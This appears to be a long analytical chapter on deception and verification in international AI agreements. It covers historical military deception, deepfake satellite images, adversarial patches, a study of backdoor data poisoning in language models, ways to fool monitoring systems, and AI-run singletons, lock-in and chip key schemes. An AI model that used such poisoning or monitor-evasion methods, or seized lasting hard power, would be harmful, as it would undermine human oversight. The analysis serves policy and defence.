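The alarm system in the earlier example caught 90 percent of cheaters and falsely flagged 10 percent of honest countries. Those figures were for a system that nobody was trying to fool. A rival that planned to cheat would try to lower the detection rate, and it might also gain by raising the false alarm rate.

Governments deceived each other's intelligence services long before AI existed. Their methods depended on what they wanted the other side to believe, and a safeguard against one kind of deception may not work against another.

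### Six aims of deception

Probably the largest secret violation of an arms treaty was the Soviet germ weapons program, which expanded greatly after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which appeared to make civilian medicines. The convention has no formal verification, as Baker and colleagues note. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors repeated this story on a visit to the United States in 1988, and some American scientists found it plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected the following year, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

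Other deceivers want to look stronger than they are. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how the Allies invented an army in southeastern England before the Normandy landings in 1944. They built fake headquarters, staged equipment for German planes to photograph, broadcast heavy radio traffic and gave the command to General George Patton, whom the Germans expected to lead the main attack. Germany held its reserves near Calais for an invasion that never came there. AI now makes it easier to illustrate false claims of strength. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russian sources use AI-generated videos to claim control of places Russia has not captured.

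A country can also fake weakness. At Cannae in 216 BCE, Hannibal put his weaker troops in the center of his line, where the Romans would see them. The Romans attacked the center, and his stronger troops closed in from both sides. The Romans could see almost his whole army but misread his plan, so complete transparency about his forces would not have saved them.

Faking restraint is more dangerous for verification, because it can fool inspectors on site. In June 1944 the Nazis let a Red Cross delegate visit Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp in occupied Czechoslovakia, and he wrote a favorable report. Before the visit, they had planted gardens, painted buildings and sent about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz so that the ghetto would look less crowded.

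A state can frame a third party so that the victim blames the wrong culprit. Hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained imitations of North Korean code. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Russia has also accused Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the Washington think tank CSIS argues that this undermined trust in the Biological Weapons Convention.

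Finally, a deceiver may produce so many false signals that the other side stops responding to real ones. Egypt repeatedly moved troops toward the Suez Canal for exercises in 1973. Israel called up reserves that May, at great expense, and no attack came. When Egypt prepared to attack in October, Israeli intelligence mistook the preparations for another exercise.

The same method works on public opinion. After chlorine killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, Russian officials claimed the attack was staged. That year Russian military intelligence also tried to hack the international chemical weapons inspectorate, and Inkstick's *Arms Control in Today's Disinformation Environment Part III* treats the attempt as part of a wider effort to make blame hard to establish. The inspectorate did not blame the Syrian air force until 2023. In the meantime, Russia only needed enough people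 to doubt the inspectors, even if no one believed its own version.

### What AI changes

The Allies needed many people and months of work to fake an army, but on July 30, 2026, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let anyone alter a satellite picture by typing a description. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo that the analyst Matt Korda made with the feature, next to a real one. Google told critics that every such picture carried a hidden watermark that people could check, but researchers quickly showed that this safeguard was unreliable. Google suspended the feature the next day.

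Korda does not expect pictures like these to start wars by themselves, and a government with its own satellites can take another photograph. Such pictures may do more damage to efforts to prove a violation publicly. If a government exposes one with commercial pictures, as Vaynman hoped, the accused government can now answer with pictures of its own. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) open *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* with the American strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, and write that generative AI offers every side the chance to "trade documented reality for permanent doubt".

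AI systems that analyze pictures also make mistakes that people would not. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that printed patterns can lower an aerial detector's confidence that a vehicle is present, though the patterns that worked best on a screen were not the best outdoors. They assumed that the deceiver knew exactly how the detector worked. Rivals in a treaty would want to examine a shared monitoring system before they trusted it, and what they learned would help them fool it.

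A deceiver could also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Developers train language models on text from the public internet, which anyone can add to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on data that included tainted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, though 100 were too few for any of them. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the tainted documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data.

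The poisoned models behaved normally when the phrase was absent, so ordinary tests could miss the flaw. The effect was crude, since the models produced only gibberish, and the largest model was small by current standards. In another experiment, further training on clean text weakened a similar flaw. But the study shows that bigger models can't be counted on to dilute the poison.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a rival may taint an AI assistant's training data so that the assistant gives analysts a subtly slanted summary of events in the South China Sea. Tools that detect fake pictures would not help, because the pictures would be real.

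These weaknesses would matter less if governments relied on many models that made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

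Copies of one model add even less. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, the copies answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy working alone.

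*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At that level of correlation, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper measured ordinary mistakes, not responses to deliberate deception, but a trick that fools one government's AI may well fool its allies' AI too.

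### Fog-of-war machines

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) proposed that armed forces could combine such methods in "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception automatically. These systems would learn from complete data about their owner's forces, then arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that the enemy's sensors gave a misleading picture.

A rival could also deceive by confusing observers, without presenting a convincing false picture. Geist and Blumenthal point to an AI-generated image that looks like an ordinary room until the viewer notices that it contains no recognizable object. A battlefield arranged the same way might make no sense to people or machines. Software that detects fakes would help little, because it has to learn from genuine examples and the state being observed could mix fakes into its genuine signals.

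Geist developed the idea in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Insight Turkey's review of the book, he expects governments to seek safety by blinding their rivals rather than protecting their weapons directly. They would create situations with several plausible explanations, none of which the rival could confirm or rule out.

Deception that hides nuclear weapons could strengthen deterrence, because weapons that nobody can find are safe from a first strike, but it would make verification harder. Geist and Blumenthal expect that countries would no longer be able to judge the offense-defense balance at all, and that even sincere efforts at openness might fail because each side would suspect the other of staging what it showed. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a US special operations leader's warning that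 such deception makes a large war more likely.

Deception has always looked attractive in theory, but commanders have used it sparingly because it takes troops and equipment away from the fighting, may not work, and does more harm than good if the enemy sees through it. AI may reduce these drawbacks. The legal scholar Corn writes in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that armed forces are already using generative AI to imitate radar, heat and sound signals, so that one side's machines deceive the other's.

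The main reply to Geist is that several independent sensors are expensive to fool together. To fool a camera, a dummy missile launcher only has to look right. To fool radar as well, it must reflect like metal, and to fool a heat sensor, it must be as warm as a real launcher. It also needs crews, fuel deliveries and tire tracks. Each addition brings the dummy's cost closer to that of a real launcher. Suppose a decoy has a 30 percent chance of fooling each of three sensors. It fools all three less than 3 percent of the time if the chances are independent, but 30 percent of the time if whatever fools one sensor also fools the others.

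The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a nuclear agreement that would rely on satellites alone for verification. Radar satellites could watch for unexplained traffic around warhead stores. The paper concedes that some uncertainty would remain, but predicts that deception would become steadily more expensive.

This reply is stronger for AI data centers than for missile trucks. A state has to hide a truck only until the attack is over, but it would have to hide a secret data center's power supply, cooling and staff for months. More sensors also help less against a rival that wants only to cause confusion, since it succeeds as soon as the sensors give conflicting readings.

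### What manipulated alarms mean

Suppose again that A sees a 5 percent chance that B is cheating, and that the system's error rates are annual. Decoys might raise the false alarm rate from 10 to 30 percent, and better concealment might cut the detection rate from 90 to 45 percent.

| | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 32% | 0.6% |
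| Decoys | 14% | 0.7% |
| Concealment | 19% | 3% |
| Both | 7% | 4% |

Decoys mostly make an alarm less believable, while concealment mostly makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. When both are used, A's estimate barely moves from its initial 5 percent, whether or not there is an alarm. In the earlier example, demanding an extra inspection was worthwhile only if the estimate was above about 8 percent, so A would no longer demand one even after an alarm.

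The starting figure of 5 percent may also be too low. In the inspection example, only a detection chance of at least 60 percent would deter B. A 45 percent chance would not, so concealment makes cheating more likely as well as harder to detect.

Decoys have this effect only if honest countries set off false alarms too, because otherwise a sudden rise in alarms would expose the cheaters. An honest country may use decoys to protect its missiles from attack. A country that plans to cheat next year might set off alarms this year and let inspectors find nothing, much as Egypt's exercises led Israel to ignore its own warnings. A third country that disliked the agreement might also set off alarms to wreck it.

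### When manipulated verification is worse than none

Manipulation does the most harm when the targeted state does not suspect it, because that state may keep responding to its system's alarms as before. A state that knows how unreliable its system has become can ignore the alarms and be no worse off than if it had no system.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A loses 6 if it fails to stop a cheater and 0.5 if it demands an inspection of an honest country, and that an inspection always stops a cheater. With no monitoring, A does nothing and loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 on average. If A demands an inspection after every alarm from the original system, its average loss falls to about 0.08. Under both kinds of manipulation, the loss rises to about 0.31, slightly more than with no system.

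The harm grows if A gives up other protection because it trusts the system. Suppose keeping idle chips and trained staff in reserve costs A 0.1 a year and would cut its loss from undetected cheating by 4, from 6 to 2. The reserve is worth keeping if the chance of cheating is above 0.1/4, or 2.5 percent. After a year with no alerts, A puts the chance at 0.6 percent and disbands the reserve. If B has been concealing its work, the true chance is 3 percent, and A should have kept the reserve.

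Acting on planted evidence could be even worse. If B framed a third country and A sabotaged that country's data centers, A would have made a new enemy and left the real cheater alone. The law might do little to discourage B. Corn cites an expert manual that holds whoever seizes control of an enemy's weapon responsible for how it is used, but it is much harder to argue that misleading the enemy amounts to control.

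### Tools that one side supplies

A country may suspect a monitoring tool just because a rival provided it. American cryptography drew this kind of suspicion for years. In 2000 the United States adopted a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve and did not explain where the seeds came from.

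The standard scrambles each seed with a hash function and uses the result to define the curve, so the NSA could not choose a curve directly. But it could have tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone able to choose among about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds might have done this, if a suitable class of weak curves existed.

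The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence also secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines, many of them rigged, to more than 100 countries.

The origin of the seeds remained a mystery until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI had traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The best earlier explanation, recalled by a longtime NSA employee, was that they came from a joke about giving two colleagues a raise. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the method and got the same seeds. He calculates that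 even if the NSA had chosen freely among all the clock times in 1997 and 1998, it would have had barely 2<sup>30</sup> options, about a trillion times fewer than the suspected attack required.

This makes a backdoor much less plausible, though it is still a small puzzle why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds the method produces. Most specialists had trusted the curves all along, but speculation had damaged other people's confidence in a sound system, which is partly why Valsorda offered a reward for the answer.

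The NSA could have prevented the dispute by explaining the seeds when it supplied them. For a treaty, both sides could contribute to any number that has to be random, as in the gateway design described earlier. The way the mystery ended is also encouraging, because anyone can repeat the calculation that cleared the NSA. A Chinese official, who might well discount an American company's word about an American agency, would not have to trust either of them.

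A monitoring AI would be much harder to clear of suspicion. The seeds were short numbers with a simple origin. A large model consists of billions of numbers produced by a long training process, and no quick calculation can show that its supplier did not plant a weakness. A government offered such a model by its rival could reasonably refuse it even if the rival had planted nothing.

### Which safeguards would help

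Running several models guards against deception better when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two models misses 10 percent of fakes. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of fakes get past both. If half the fakes that get past the first also get past the second, 5 percent get past both.

Buying models from different companies is not enough to make their mistakes independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested choosing models by how differently they produce text, as judged from their answers to unrelated questions. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is useful but small, and nobody was trying to deceive the models in this test.

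Physical checks like those Fujimoto and Benz describe for nuclear weapons are more promising, because they do not share the models' weaknesses and any trained expert can repeat them. Fake pictures of a data center or tainted text on the internet might fool a model, but neither can make a meter show that the site is using 100 megawatts of electricity. A physical check can also settle a dispute that two AI systems cannot. But someone has to get close enough to take the measurement, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security, and the owner may tamper with the meter.

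Records of where data came from would help against some kinds of deception. Breaking Defense's article calls for standards that trace the training data of any AI used in defense or intelligence. Cameras could likewise digitally sign each picture as they took it, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, but the signature would not show whether a missile in the picture was real or a plywood decoy.

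In the joint tests Daley proposes, each side could try to fool the system and measure how much its error rates changed. The results would probably be too optimistic, because a government that had found a very good trick would benefit from saving it for later. The tests also require openness about the system. Help Net Security suggests that countries share model weights, code, training data and logs for inspection, which is much of what a deceiver would need. Each side could reduce this risk by also running a private system that its rival had never seen and so could not practice against.

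Scher and Thiergart designed their methods on the assumption that the likely cheaters are well-funded governments, and they still expect a combination of several imperfect methods to work. That expectation is most plausible when the methods fail for different reasons. A whistleblower and a power meter are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, but two AI systems analyzing the same satellite pictures could be.

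Human review is slower and easier to overwhelm. Among 1,000 countries, the original system would raise 140 alarms a year, and decoys would increase this to 330 without exposing any more cheaters. Corn doubts that people can keep pace with AI-generated information even without decoys. Reviewers are most useful when a treaty allows weeks to examine an alarm. They can ask whether someone wanted them to see the evidence.

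People also tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. The Germans who waited at Calais had expected the invasion there before the Allies gave them any reason to. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own prevailing view, but Hamas still took Israel by surprise in October 2023.

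## How a global monitoring system could become centralized control

A monitoring system that nobody could fool would be useful for much more than checking compliance with a treaty. Its operator would know where the world's most powerful computers were and what they were doing, and might be able to switch them off. Buterin objected that universal surveillance requires a hegemon to run it. If he is right, two rivals who built such a system to avoid being dominated by each other could both end up under the control of whoever ran it.

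### From coverage to control

The argument has four premises:

1. Reliable verification needs wide coverage, because a cheater will use whatever the system does not cover.
2. Wide coverage gives the operator information about everyone it covers, and often the means to deny them something they need.
3. The operator can use both for purposes that have nothing to do with the agreement.
4. An operator with no rivals could keep this power indefinitely.

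The coverage a monitoring system needs depends on what the agreement limits. AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* outlines a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check on each other by tracking chips, building mechanisms into them and keeping an international registry. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, developed this into a longer plan, *AI 2040*, which several critics called a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge, and a registry of AI chips would not record what most people do. But coverage would probably have to grow, because inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improve, and enforcing a ban on research means watching researchers as well.

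A system can monitor an activity without having the power to block it. Aarne and Petrie point out that if chips only report what they have done, chip owners always know what they are proving and can refuse an unlawful request. But refusing would look like cheating, and the agreement would not deter violations unless someone could punish them. The member governments can hold that power instead of the body that collects the information.

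The evidence for the third premise is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without coming to govern any country. It has no weapons, depends on its members for money and refers violations to the UN Security Council. In Iraq, however, the CIA used weapons inspections to help people plotting a coup. This suggests that an inspectorate can be dangerous even if it doesn't seek power itself, because a powerful member with access to the inspectors can abuse the inspections.

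Monitoring by itself does not eliminate rivals. Two nuclear powers that inspect each other's data centers still have their nuclear weapons, unless the inspections help one disarm the other. Agreements also tend to end. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the *AI 2040* team estimates a chance of about 10 percent that a secret project would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without detection, and a chance of about 50 percent that the deal would have dissolved or badly degraded by 2040. On those estimates, the deal's collapse is a more pressing danger than the deal becoming permanent.

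### Two powers watching each other

The four premises are weakest when a few powers monitor each other, because each power can stop cooperating if another abuses what it learns, and no power depends on a central operator.

Other countries have less protection, because China and the United States would check each other but nobody could check the two of them acting together. Scher and colleagues want few other countries to have a say over changes to their draft treaty, so that it can adapt quickly. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else, using access to AI infrastructure as a reward and sanctions as a penalty, and to disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. They acknowledge that the treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the world's present course is riskier.

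Two powers could also start monitoring before agreeing who would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see all use of computing power but includes no decision procedures. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, asks who would set the limits on AI's abilities, inspect sites linked to the military and keep the technological lead. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which he expects Washington to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If the two governments left these questions open, whoever settled them later could use the working monitoring system as leverage.

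### An international authority

In 1946 the United States proposed an international nuclear authority with far more power than any inspectorate has had since. The idea came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They concluded that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on nuclear weapons if countries ran plants that could make material for either reactors or bombs. They recommended that the authority control uranium mining and run the dangerous plants itself. This would make inspection much easier, because any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

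The panel also considered what would happen if a country seized the authority's plants. It wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that a seizure would warn other countries and leave them with plants of their own.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it did not want to give up its veto to a body in which America's friends would have a majority. At the end of 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never adopted. A better plan might have failed too, because Stalin was already building a bomb.

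The Baruch Plan supports the first two premises. Its designers wanted to verify a ban, but they ended up proposing ownership because civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were so hard to tell apart. Those uses are even harder to tell apart in AI. A single international project that developed all the most advanced AI would likewise make outside projects easier to recognize as violations, but it would also own the most powerful technology in the world.

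### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for universal surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been harmless or have brought both benefit and harm, but one day humanity may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear explosion from ordinary materials. If one person in a million wanted to do it, that would be about 8,000 people, and police who acted only after a crime could not prevent the explosions.

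Bostrom describes a monitoring system that might stop people from building dangerous weapons. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings in real time, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be making one. He does not recommend building the system now, and he warns that it could make it easy for a government to become totalitarian. He suggests reducing this danger by requiring several independent parties to approve the system's use and by showing officials only the information they need.

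Bostrom's other black balls include a technology that gives great powers a strong reason to strike first. Freedom tags would do little about that problem, because it requires restraining a handful of governments. The case for watching everyone therefore depends on small groups being able to cause enormous harm. If AI lets a few people engineer a pandemic and no defense is available, an agreement between the United States and China about data centers will not be enough.

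Critics doubt that global surveillance would be safer than the risks it is meant to prevent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that totalitarian governments have fallen partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and could see that freer countries were doing better. The leaders of a world government would have no freer countries to compare it with. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes Bostrom's wider outlook, cites the surveillance proposal as an example of how fear of extinction can make extreme measures seem reasonable. The system might also work poorly. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, police would have about 8,000 false alarms to investigate daily.

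### A single power by agreement

Rivals might also create a singleton on purpose. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has suggested that AI could end the Thucydides trap, in which a rising power and a declining one drift into war. An openly speculative argument building on this suggestion is that competition for control of the future may end in one of two ways. AI may speed up growth so much that one country outgrows all the others. Otherwise, if nobody knows who would win, every side would do better to let AI systems negotiate a settlement in which each gives up hard power (the ability to coerce others by force) for a guaranteed share of the benefits.

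Rival great powers have not given up their weapons because the first to disarm would be at the mercy of the rest. The American states and the members of the European Union gave up some independence to a common authority, but rival great powers have never had an enforcer they could all trust. An AI system in control of weapons might be that enforcer if it could detect and punish violations, keep each side's secrets, and follow fixed rules for as long as it existed.

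Two sides with opposed goals could still reach a settlement. In the original bargaining example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If the stake could not be divided, both would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, which would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The exception is when one side wants to hurt the other as an end in itself, because the other's losses would then make war more attractive to that side.

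Leaders could accept the deal without understanding every detail. By then, AI might be running much of their economies and armed forces, and the systems they already relied on could explain why the deal was better than the alternative. The settlement could also come gradually. Small agreements would grow into larger ones because everyone would rather remove the threat of force permanently than leave the balance open to a later challenge. Eventually, one AI-run institution would hold all hard power, though it might leave matters such as culture alone. It could last forever because it would not die and would have no outside rivals.

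Supporters of the argument concede that it could fail. A country might have committed itself never to bargain. Each side would also struggle to verify the AI systems, even one they had trained together, because any method of verification must itself be verified. Supporters reply that a deal needs only enough certainty to be better than war, and they guess, without much confidence, that sufficiently powerful AI could provide it. But it might not do so before someone gained a decisive advantage. The settlement would also favor whoever held power when the parties made it. If the AI systems were personally loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

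One sympathetic reader thought that deals of this kind were likely if several powers had advanced AI, and that they would improve the future by replacing blind competition with deliberate choice. Another objected that higher stakes might make the risk of losing intolerable and lead to war instead. Answering this objection would require showing that AI improves cooperation faster than it increases the danger that one side takes everything, which the argument does not do. Faster change makes commitment problems worse, a point conceded in the argument, and pressure to negotiate does not help if the means of enforcing a deal arrive too late.

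It is also doubtful that small agreements would lead to a permanent one. A rising country that does not expect an attack would rather wait, because permanent terms agreed today would reflect its present weakness. The INF Treaty and New START both ended without a successor. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) suggests that a grand bargain may be too ambitious for now, but also warns that agreeing only on what is possible today could lock both countries into rules that AI soon makes obsolete.

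### Whether anything could last that long

Earlier empires ended because rulers died, successors wanted different things, officials became corrupt or enemies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes. An institution run by AI could store an exact description of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors. If its systems began to drift from those goals, it could compare them with older copies and restore the originals. The authors think that, without a serious rival, such an institution could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

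*AGI and Lock-in* argues that this would be possible, not that it is likely. It also assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, which they cannot yet do. Holden Karnofsky had argued in his essays that this century might fix humanity's course for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later partly filled that gap.

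If lock-in is possible, the timing of an agreement matters. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some good deals are available only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. This counts against the usual advice to put off irreversible decisions until people know more.

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of gaining control of everything. Both are cautious and would rather have half of everything than a 50 percent chance of having it all. If the value of a share is its square root, the gamble is worth 0.5 to each side, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.25. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each side between 0.25 and 0.75. If A's chance rises to 90 percent, A will insist on at least 0.81, while B will accept as little as 0.01. The range of splits acceptable to both shrinks from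 0.5 to 0.18, and it disappears once A is certain to win.

Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal. A party that minds risk less could insure a more cautious one against a future that is poorer than expected. Parties that disagree about morality could agree that each gets a larger share of resources if a trusted AI judges its view to be right. A power-sharing deal could prevent a singleton by leaving more than one party with influence, but it would probably depend on AI for monitoring and enforcement, and the enforcer might become the singleton.

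Forethought worries that people would commit to deals before they were wise enough. It suggests requiring them to show that they understand the terms, capping the share of future resources they can stake, and canceling deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. A reader pointed out that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they no longer needed the other side. The power to cancel deals would give such parties another way to break promises, unless someone they could not control decided which deals were misconceived.

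### Chips that enforce rules

The guarantee processors described earlier could restrict the AI chips beside them as well as report on them. Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which nearly all AI chips would not run work that broke international rules, such as training a model above a certain size before it had passed safety tests. No country could leave the agreement suddenly, because none could change the rules alone.

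Engineers would make many of the real decisions when they turned the rules into software, because they would choose what each chip should measure. A chip can count operations, but it usually cannot detect whether a calculation will help a doctor or a terrorist. Governments might then add powers that depend on judgment, such as requiring each chip to have a regularly renewed license from the government of the country where it runs. If a country claimed to have lost a shipment of chips, the missing chips would soon stop working, but officials could also refuse to renew licenses to shut down a critic's company. A region lock, which turns a chip off if it is too far from an approved server, gives officials less room to target particular owners.

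Aarne and Petrie suggest that denial could also be mutual, with each bloc able to disable much of the other's AI computing. They would not expect anyone to use this power often, but it would give a country that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. This would concentrate less power than a single off switch, though a country that had secretly freed its own chips from the control could disable everyone else's.

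In their basic design, a few major powers each hold a secret signing key, and the chips accept new rules only if all of them sign. Smaller countries might share a key. The factory builds the matching public keys into each processor, which is another reason for rivals to watch the factory together. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, so nobody can keep using an old one. If the key holders can't agree on a replacement, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

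### Five keys out of seven

Suppose instead that there are seven key holders and any five can change the rules. Three can then block a change. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives two, but if two refuse, five can still sign.)

Suppose that passing a rule takes five of seven keys. The United States and two allies hold three, China and a partner hold two, and two nonaligned countries hold one each. The American group can block any rule by itself, and with both nonaligned countries it can pass any rule, including one that slows down a kind of chip used mainly in China. China's group and the nonaligned countries have only four keys, so they can't do the same to the United States. China would probably insist on a third key or a veto. If each group had three keys and a nonaligned country had the seventh, neither group could change the rules without a signature from the other.

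An outsider could also take over the system by stealing keys or forcing their holders to cooperate. The table assumes that the outsider has a 10 percent chance of succeeding with each key, independent of the others.

| Signatures required | Chance of controlling enough keys to impose a rule | Chance of controlling enough keys to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
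| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring more signatures makes the system harder to capture but easier to paralyze. Insiders are much more dangerous than outsiders. A group that already has three keys needs only two of the other four to impose a rule, and its chance of getting them is 5.2 percent, about 300 times an outsider's chance of getting the five it needs. If all seven governments stored their keys in the same kind of hardware, a single flaw could expose every key.

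Blocking is more serious when rules expire. If extending the old rules also required five signatures, any three holders could threaten to lock down every chip in the world by refusing to sign. If it required only one, a single government could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers after agreeing to stricter ones. Requiring four signatures avoids both problems, though four holders acting together could still lock down every chip.

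The most important rule governs changes to the list of key holders. If five signatures can change the list, five members can expel the other two and lower the requirement to three signatures. Three of the remaining five can then expel two more. A system that began with seven governments could end up controlled by three without anyone stealing a key. The designers could prevent this by fixing the list permanently in the hardware, but then nobody could replace a lost key or decide what to do if a member broke up, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

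### Limits on the operator

A narrow scope is the simplest protection. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, never on personal devices. They would also like the chips to always allow small computations, whatever rules are in force. This would work like a bill of rights, though they expect it to be hard to build into the first versions. Exempting small computations does little harm to verification as long as dangerous AI needs large clusters. As algorithms improve, the exempt computations will become more powerful, and governments will want to narrow the exemption.

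Expiry dates can protect people from centralized control or strengthen it, depending on what happens to the chips afterward. If the operator's authority lapses and the chips become unrestricted, the operator has to keep persuading its members to renew that authority. If the rules lapse and the chips lock, as in Aarne and Petrie's basic design, expiry gives the key holders more power. Letting the chips become unrestricted weakens verification, because a country could prepare a banned training run for the day the authority ended. Members could reduce this risk by negotiating a renewal well before that date, while the inspectors were still at work.

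Another possibility is to let rules become looser but never stricter. Owners would not have to fear abusive new rules, but the key holders could not respond to a new danger or force anyone to repair a security flaw. This would make the most sense if a disaster had frightened governments into starting with very strict rules.

A right to leave limits abuse because an operator that mistreats its members will lose them. But the same right lets a cheater leave just before it would have been caught. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In the earlier timing example, A needed two months to decide on a response and four to carry it out, so a notice period of more than six months would protect A if the restrictions stayed in force throughout. Rule-enforcing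 chips could help by blocking banned work until the notice period ended.

Permanent membership can even make cheating more attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise the first side to break the agreement wins with probability *q*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Cheating does not pay if

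*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as *q* is below 74 percent. If chips only report what they do, the victim can abandon the agreement as soon as it notices a breach, which might limit *q* to 60 percent. If chips enforce the rules and the cheater has found a way around them, the victim's own chips would still restrict it. That might raise *q* to 80 percent, making cheating worthwhile. The result depends heavily on how much leaders want to win. If *W* is 2, the agreement is unstable even with *q* at 60 percent.

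Divided control can interfere with verification if it applies to every decision. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, either great power can block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Verification would be safer if any major member could start an inspection but several had to agree before anyone's chips were shut down. Inspectors could then move quickly, but no member could punish another on its own. A member could still harass a rival with constant inspections, so each member would need a yearly limit on how many it could start.

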